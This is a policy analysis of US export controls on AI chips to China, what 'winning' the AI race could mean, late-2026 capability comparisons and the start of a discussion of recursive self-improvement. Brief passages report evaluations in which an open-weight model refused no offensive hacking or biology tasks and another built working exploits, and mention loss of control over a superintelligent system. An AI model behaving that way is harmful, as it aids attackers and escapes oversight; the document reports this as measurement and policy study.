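# Policy timing and the U.S.–China AI race: how urgency shapes export controls, and what winning would mean

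## Background: AI chips, US export controls and the decisions since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get government permission before they sell China the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence, or the machines that make such chips. These rules are export controls, which are legal limits on sending a product, software or technology to a foreign destination, user or use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives their stated aims as keeping the US lead in chips and AI and slowing China's development of competing capabilities, including military ones. The Biden and Trump administrations have since rewritten the rules, suspended some and declined to enforce others, usually citing a race with China.

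Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the reason for the controls three weeks before the first rule appeared. In a speech recounted by The Wire China (2025), he said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible." The phrase leaves open what the lead is in, how large it has to be and by what date. Whether a control adds to the lead depends on both what it covers and when it takes effect.

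### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the parameters by running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), this work moved to the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first designed to draw images, because it can perform many small multiplications at the same time, which an ordinary processor cannot.

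Large models' need for computation doubles every six to ten months, according to figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, while the speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every 17 months. Developers cover much of the difference by buying more chips and wiring them together. In late 2024, a leading data center might hold 100,000 GPUs costing tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. This processing capacity is usually called compute. Chip controls are meant to widen the compute gap, which is the ratio between the compute available to US firms and that available to Chinese firms.

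A government can apply export controls at several points in the supply chain. The obvious one is the finished chip, which Nvidia typically designs and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes. Another is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. With slower memory, an expensive processor spends much of its time idle. An industry analyst quoted by CSIS estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

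The United States also restricts chipmaking tools, because controls on chips and memory would achieve little if China could buy the equipment to make its own. The most important tools are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) identify three bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips: making the processors, making the memory, and packaging the two together. They judge the processors the hardest to replicate. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, already makes some AI chips for Huawei by passing the silicon through older lithography machines several times. The United States tried to make this workaround harder with its December 2024 controls.

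The last point of control is rented computing capacity. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data center without possessing them. A rule that covers only chip shipments to China does not restrict this remote access.

### How an export control works

The legal basis for US chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the president to regulate exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The act directs the president to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, keeps the list of controlled items and decides on licenses. BIS has issued many of its chip rules as interim final rules, which take effect before public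 comment.

A typical control combines a license requirement with a review policy. The license requirement means an exporter needs government permission for a given export, and the review policy sets out how officials should judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials deny applications by default but may still approve a sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard this policy as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits.

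A government can therefore open or close a market without changing the license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for Nvidia's H200 chip. Exporters still need a license to ship it to China, but the Bureau now reviews applications case by case if exporters meet certain conditions. They must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any US customer's order and that their shipments to China will not exceed half of their shipments to US customers. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

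To decide which chips need a license, BIS relies chiefly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which was the limit in the October 2022 rule. That rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the connection without changing the processor. Later versions dropped the connection test and added one for performance per unit of chip area. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review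 up to a TPP of 21,000, with a separate limit on memory speed.

The Entity List names foreign companies and people whom the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy, and exporters need a license to sell them controlled goods. The list has covered only those it names, which is a weakness. When Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese consortium in 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list Honor, and the firm resumed dealing with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that suspension in effect.

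Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can claim control over sales of goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never pass through the United States. It used this power in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in December 2024 to restrict the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix sell to China. The December 2024 version also covers foreign chipmaking tools that contain a chip made with US equipment. CSIS observes that this could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world, though Japanese and Dutch firms are exempt when they export from their home countries if their governments apply equivalent controls. US controls also apply to people. The October 2022 rules restricted US citizens and residents from supporting certain chip production in China, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records.

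Country Group D:5 in US regulations covers countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and with it Hong Kong, and the chip rules generally treat Macau the same way. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer is located. For example, a sale to a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary needs a license, just as a sale to the parent does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement after exporters asked whether it still applied.

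### The decisions, October 2022 to November 2026

The table leaves out routine additions to the Entity List. "Tightening" means that a decision, taken alone, made it harder for Chinese firms to get compute or the means to produce it, and "loosening" means that it made this easier. Two entries are unclear. One is a draft rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, which Commerce pulled before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The other is the guidance on subsidiaries abroad, which BIS says added nothing new. Sources differ on when the license requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip began. A Congressional Research Service table gives May 2025, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier dates the new chip restrictions to April, which matches Nvidia's securities filing. For the newest rule,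 the table follows *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Decision | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce requires licenses to send China advanced AI chips and equipment for making them | Tightening | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Commerce extends the controls to chips redesigned to fall just below the 2022 limits | Tightening | Congressional Research Service |
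| December 2024 | Commerce restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools, and lists 140 more entities | Tightening | CSIS |
| January 2025 | Commerce issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips | Tightening | GAO |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China | Tightening | Miller & Chevalier |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosening | GAO |
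| May 2025 | Commerce requires licenses for chip-design software sold to China | Tightening | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | Commerce drops the software requirement after Beijing agrees to resume licensing rare earth magnets | Loosening | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | Commerce clears the H20 for China; terms reported in August give the government 15% of proceeds | Loosening | Congressional Research Service |
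| September 2025 | Commerce extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Tightening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2025 | Commerce suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Loosening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, with 25% going to the government | Loosening | Congressional Research Service |
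| January 2026 | Commerce moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | Loosening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| March 2026 | Commerce withdraws a draft rule on worldwide chip licenses | Unclear | Bloomberg Government |
| May 2026 | Commerce restates that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licenses | Unclear | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | Commerce extends the suspension of the affiliates rule to January 10, 2027 | Loosening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
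| November 2026 | Commerce requires licenses for chips in data centers that give Chinese firms significant remote access, and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Tightening | Morrison Foerster |

Morrison Foerster reads the whole record as a progressive expansion of controls, "albeit in fits and starts." That describes the years up to April 2025 well, when every decision in the table tightened the controls, but it is less accurate for what followed. Of the next twelve decisions, seven loosened the controls and only three tightened them. Of those three, the software requirement and the affiliates rule each lasted about six weeks or less, and the remote-access rule took effect only on November 19, 2026.

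Some entries also matter much more than others. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with the most powerful one that Nvidia could export to restricted countries. Under the rules in force in January 2025, the chip sold in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the exportable one. Permission to sell the H200 cut that to 3.54 times, the same gap that the original 2022 limits would have left. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. These are peak figures for single chips. They leave out memory, which matters a great deal for inference, and the number of chips each side can get.

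### Who decides, and what they stand to gain or lose

Commerce runs the licensing system and is criticized both for chips that end up with the Chinese military and for sales that US exporters lose. According to CSIS, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a few hundred staff for trillions of dollars of exports, so the bureau relies heavily on companies to police themselves. BIS also doesn't always write the rules it issues. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

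The Treasury already administers limits on US investment in Chinese chips and AI. Those limits are less effective if Chinese firms can rent the computing power they are barred from buying. The Treasury also has to protect the US economy from Chinese retaliation. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments, has the most direct stake in the lead that Sullivan described and would be held responsible for losing it.

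Congress gave the executive branch its export-control powers by law and could take some of them back. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licenses for certain chips to China unless Congress approved each license by joint resolution. Members disagree about the H200 sales, but they lose influence whenever a president settles chip policy in talks with Beijing.

Nvidia wants to sell its chips in China. The license requirement for its H20 chip left it with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that shutting US firms out of China helps Chinese chipmakers, who he says are "nanoseconds behind us" (quoted in Energy Daily's timeline of the dispute). He may be right, but his company also stands to gain billions of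 dollars if policymakers accept his argument.

Strict controls benefit the American developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These developers compete with Chinese laboratories and buy the same scarce chips, so the controls weaken their rivals and leave more chips for American developers, while chip sellers bear most of the lost revenue. Cloud companies that rent capacity to Chinese customers lose business under the November 2026 rule. Chinese developers get fewer and worse chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had scaled back to comply with the 2022 limits. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese work on compute efficiency and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, grew as the restrictions tightened, though their data cannot show that the restrictions caused this growth.

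Beijing wants access to foreign technology while it works to stop depending on it. Its self-reliance policy of replacing foreign chips and tools with Chinese ones long predates the 2022 controls. A 2014 plan aimed for a world-leading chip industry by 2030. These two aims help explain why Chinese officials could press Washington for easier access to HBM in 2025 while discouraging Chinese firms from buying the H20. Beijing can also bargain with its own export controls. It has suspended its curbs on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals with both civilian and military uses, until January 27, 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that a separate ban on dual-use exports to those entities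 is suspended for two months from November 10, 2026. That suspension ends on almost the same day in January as the American suspension of the affiliates rule.

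## What winning could mean, and how each version would be scored

People mean at least seven different things by "winning" the AI race with China. Some of these goals call for denying China chips, others call for selling more chips abroad, and a few have little to do with exports. The goals also have different deadlines. An export control that takes three years to have much effect is no help in a two-year contest, but it could still matter in one that lasts decades.

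Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, describe five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. In four of them, the United States and China compete to invent the best AI, bring it into military and intelligence agencies, spread it through the economy, and supply the technology on which other countries run AI. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in invention and a much weaker position in the rest. They include strict export controls only in their advice on invention. For the other races, they recommend measures such as tax credits for industrial AI, financing for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, and sharing information with Beijing about AI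 incidents.

The White House put most of these goals into *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It compared the contest to the space race, in a line quoted by the national-security site Lawfare. The White House called for faster adoption by businesses and the armed forces, exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and more resistance to Chinese influence in international standards bodies. It also described denying adversaries advanced compute as a matter of national security. It did not rank these aims. The Commerce Department cleared Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China the same month.

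### Getting there first, or staying ahead

The most dramatic goal is to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kahl and Mitre describe AGI as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Others use a less demanding definition, a system that can do most of the work people do. Several American AI developers are openly trying to build AGI. In Washington, the goal appeals most to those who think the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough that the country could impose outcomes on rivals who could not catch up.

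This goal has no date, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. It has no agreed test either, so two governments could disagree about whether the race was over. It implies the strictest export policy, which is to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute, and accept the lost sales. Timing matters more for this goal than for any other, since a control helps only if it reduces Chinese compute before AGI arrives.

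Jake Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" is a different goal because it has no end point. The usual measure is how many months Chinese developers need to match the best American model, and Washington has to defend that lead every year. This goal also implies denying China chips and tools, then revising the limits as Chinese chips improve. But those who want a lead of a certain length need to explain how the United States would use the time. Six months might be long enough to patch important software against a new kind of attack, but it is far too short to re-equip an army.

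The Lawfare article objects that the AI race has no clear finish line, unlike the space race, which had the goal of planting a flag on the Moon. It adds that superpower arms races have not historically worked the way policymakers seem to expect, with one side building a powerful system and gaining long-term influence from it. It would define American leadership by whether the country's AI is useful, reliable and safe as well as capable. Kahl and Mitre similarly suggest that if other countries can get near-frontier models soon after the first one appears, being first may matter less than using the technology well.

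### The largest share of the world market

Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as saying, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centers to models and apps. This measure implies a policy of selling the stack abroad. In their longer essay, Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Kahl and Mitre recount that Sacks cited the need to win the race in defending exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025.

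The result of Sacks's test depends on which layer of the stack one counts. If a data center in Riyadh buys Nvidia chips and runs DeepSeek's models on them, the United States has won that customer for chips but lost it for models.

The same problem complicates sales to China. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who build on its chips will stay dependent on American technology. But those developers also use the chips to train and run models that compete with American ones abroad. So Nvidia could gain market share while American model developers lose it, and Nvidia has a much bigger stake in its own share than in theirs.

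How soon anyone has to win the market depends on how hard it is for customers to switch later. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen of the two committees that issued the joint report expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, alter it and pass it on under another name.

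The chairmen are arguing for their own recommendations, which start with building an American alternative. Evidence from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many competing models, suggests that customers switch quite easily. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, only one of the nine most-used models there was Chinese in late November 2025, and a year later six of the nine were. Customers who moved that quickly could move back, but OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and a bank that has built a model into its own systems would find it harder.

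In poorer countries the contest is mostly about price and access. Kahl and Mitre argue that American companies, left to the market, invest in wealthy partner countries and neglect much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where China offers "good enough" systems and subsidized infrastructure. DeepSeek gives away both its model and its chatbot, and permission to buy expensive American chips does little for people who want a free chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* finds that DeepSeek is used most heavily in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and that its use is growing fast across Africa, where firms such as Huawei help to promote it.

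### Using AI across the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the balance of power shifts toward the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely, whoever invented them. These technologies, such as electricity or computers, raise productivity in almost every industry but take decades to spread. He contrasts this with the familiar explanation that a country gets ahead by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

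Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, then the most advanced science-based industry, but the United States still overtook its rivals. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts through American manufacturing, which depended on training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to take the lead because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. It never did, and it was slower than the United States to spread computing through the rest of its economy. Ding has also argued that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that counts of its patents and top papers therefore overstate its position.

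If Ding is right, the contest will last decades, and success would show up as faster productivity growth across many industries. Domestic policies, especially technical education, would then matter most, and export controls would be secondary. Controls could still slow China's adoption of AI, even after Chinese developers have good models, by leaving firms short of the chips needed to run them. The theory's main weakness is that its three cases all concern technologies that people had to learn to use and install. An AI that did much of that work itself might spread faster, or might help its inventor pull further ahead.

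Kahl and Mitre also treat the economy as a separate race, but they worry about a different part of it than Ding does. They think American companies excel in software but have fallen behind in physical industries. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. China's aging workforce also gives Beijing a reason to welcome automation, while the prospect of mass unemployment could make it politically explosive in the United States.

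### Armed forces, rules and disasters

Both governments want AI in their armed forces, and one stated purpose of the chip controls is to stop Chinese military uses. Success would mean having systems that soldiers and analysts rely on before any war starts. Kahl and Mitre complain that US security agencies don't get early access to the latest models and buy technology slowly, while China's policy of "civil-military fusion" helps it turn commercial technology into military capability.

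Export controls could aim to keep chips from the Chinese military, but civilian and military users use the same chips. Training compute may also not be the military's main constraint. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judges that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have held back wide deployment. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published a translation of that assessment in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). If the assessment is correct, chips that run models quickly on little power may matter more to the Chinese military than a better model.

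Winning could also mean setting the world's rules for AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the administration would keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide". That July, China published its own plan for global AI governance and proposed an international cooperation organization for AI, to be based in Shanghai. This version would be scored by how many other countries adopt one side's technical standards and laws. It has no deadline, although early standards are often hard to displace. The export policy that fits it best is to sell chips to third countries on conditions, because a government that cannot buy American chips has little reason to accept American terms for using them.

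The last measure is whether the two countries get through the development of advanced AI without a catastrophe, and both could lose by it. Kahl and Mitre list three dangers: misuse by rogue states or other groups, unintended military escalation, and loss of control over a superintelligent system. They think competition makes all three more likely because it tempts both sides to cut corners. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and argues that the race has no winners and has already held back an international framework for safe AI.

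This goal does not clearly favor one export policy over another. Denying chips might slow one group of developers and leave more time for safety work, but it might also make Beijing less willing to discuss the dangers. Kahl and Mitre want both strict controls and narrow cooperation, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear guardrails while competing intensely.

### China's stated aims

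Chinese planning documents contain dated targets, which American ones mostly lack. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030 it was to lead overall in theory, technology and applications, and to become the world's primary center of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

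The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. It aims to combine AI with six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public services. Its targets are for the use of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. Neither this document nor the 2017 plan sets a date for AGI. Of the seven goals, a lasting lead in capability is closest to the 2017 plan, and the goal based on Ding's argument is closest to AI+.

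Beijing also has aims abroad. The editors of the Chinese outlet Wenhua Zongheng mention some in the introduction to their translation of the American think tank's report, which Huxiu republished. They recall hopes that China set out at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, such as giving AI values that all humanity shares and helping the Global South close the digital divide. They add that the spread of Chinese models and other technology could break an American monopoly that Washington has used as a weapon.

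The House committees believe China is trying to make foreign users dependent on its technology. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would be an export control, and would conflict with the aim of winning users abroad.

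Official plans are better evidence of Chinese policy than American guesses about what Beijing wants, though they are imperfect. The central government uses the plans to tell ministries and local governments what it wants, but it can leave out anything it prefers to keep secret, including military programs.

### Whether there is a race at all

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to AGI is largely a Western story. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He worries that Americans who believe the story could abandon caution and prompt China to respond, which would start the race they feared.

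The people who promoted the story in Washington often had something to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement by Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, with the message "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and a link to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety regulation. The story could still be true, but these interests are a reason to check it against Chinese evidence.

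Some of that evidence supports a reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. The 2017 plan calls AI a new focus of international competition. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports another common reply, that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would gain nothing. This claim is very hard to test because the United States has been restricting Chinese access to chips since 2022, and nobody can observe what Beijing would have done otherwise.

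Part of the disagreement is about what "race" means. According to the same essay, people have long spoken of an AI race without making clear whether they meant a contest for world domination or ordinary economic competition. In 2020, a House Armed Services report recommended winning "the AI race." The Chinese documents clearly support the economic meaning, and the 2017 plan shows that the government wants to lead, but they don't show it sprinting toward AGI to dominate everyone else. Officials therefore have fairly good evidence if they justify a chip control by economic competition, but have to rely mostly on inference if they justify it by a sprint for domination.

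### The score in late 2026

Most published comparisons of model capability are between open-weight models and closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. The leading closed models are American, and every 2026 entry in a timeline of key open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) is Chinese. But not every open-weight model comes from China, and some Chinese models are closed.

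*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first date a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

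The lag depends a lot on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after, although neither model had changed. The programmer Simon Willison reported that, at Kimi's launch, only one model scored higher on a different index, by 58 points to 55. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real American lead is longer.

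China is ahead among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on the same date, or about three months behind Kimi. This comparison matters most to a company that wants to run and modify a model on its own machines.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers slightly older models and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

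A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in performance. In July the British and American governments published a joint test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

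The House committees nevertheless conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is within the British institute's range, so the committees and the testers roughly agree on the size of the lead. The committees are worried about how little protection it gives.

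Whether China is catching up also depends on the measure. The British figures show the cybersecurity gap narrowing. On Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the average lag in overall capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates the open models would soon catch up, but Mozilla campaigns for open software, and small errors in such estimates compound quickly.

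Neither country is near the top in adoption. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, which put the United States 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States had been 24th before the first quarter, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

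Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that an earlier edition put the United States at 26.3% and China at 15.4%. Microsoft works partly from data on Windows computers and adjusts for other devices. If the adjustment is too small, the figures understate use in countries where people mostly use AI on their phones. The figures also count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are a poor measure of AI use in the factories and offices that Ding's argument concerns. They are not comparable with the 70% target in AI+, which also covers devices and agents.

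China is far ahead on OpenRouter in the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) its models process. In the week to November 22, 2026, the six Chinese models in the platform's top nine processed 111 trillion tokens, more than half of all its traffic, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. Yicai Global cautions that these figures don't show global market share, because they leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps.

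If the score is revenue instead of users or tokens, the United States is winning this market, not China. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handle 78% of tokens by late November, but closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money. Much of the difference comes from AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task and reread their own work each time. Agents send 79% of the tokens, and their owners pay about 12 cents per million, compared with 41 cents for people typing requests themselves.

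| Measure | Date | Who is ahead | Size of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model, overall index | December 2026 | United States | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model, same index | December 2026 | China | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | Closed models, mostly American | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | Closed models, mostly American | 6–7 months | Barry |
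| Share of working-age people using AI | Reported February 2026 | United States over China; neither leads the world | 26.3% to 15.4% | Campus Technology |
| Tokens handled by OpenRouter's top nine models | November 2026 | China | 111 trillion to 19 trillion | Yicai Global |
| Spending on OpenRouter | November 2026 | Closed models, mostly American | Nearly three-quarters of the total | OpenRouter |

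Sacks's 80% test has no clear result either. US firms control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, according to one estimate in Foreign Affairs. The US share is close to his target for compute, but the OpenRouter traffic is far from it.

Military integration and influence over rules have no comparable public scores. Some tests are relevant to avoiding catastrophe, but the size of the lead is the wrong measure, because a model can be months behind and still be dangerous. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October, Epoch AI reported that the later GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. Anyone can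 download that model, and no government can recall it. A six-month American lead in cybersecurity therefore gives defenders about six months to prepare before the same abilities are freely available.

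## Whether being first would settle the contest

A six-month lead would be worth much more if the leader could use it to gain a permanent advantage. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the debate over chip controls now centers on whether that could happen. The disputed process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. In its full form, which nobody has achieved, models would build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in compute before AI reaches that stage. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and others on his side regard self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have a commercial interest in which view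 prevails.

The case for a decisive advantage has three steps: AI speeds up AI research, the leading side pulls further ahead, and that side turns its lead into military and economic power before anyone can catch up or intervene. If any step fails, being first may still be valuable, but it doesn't settle the contest.

### From faster research to a bigger lead

There is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR tentatively credits AI assistance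 with about 80% of the current speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

A runaway process requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so a one-time doubling of the pace would not start one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. But the easy discoveries run out, so the same rate of progress takes more and more effort.

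Researchers express the balance between the two as a number, r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, once AI did all the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. The group, which includes senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls the evidence preliminary.

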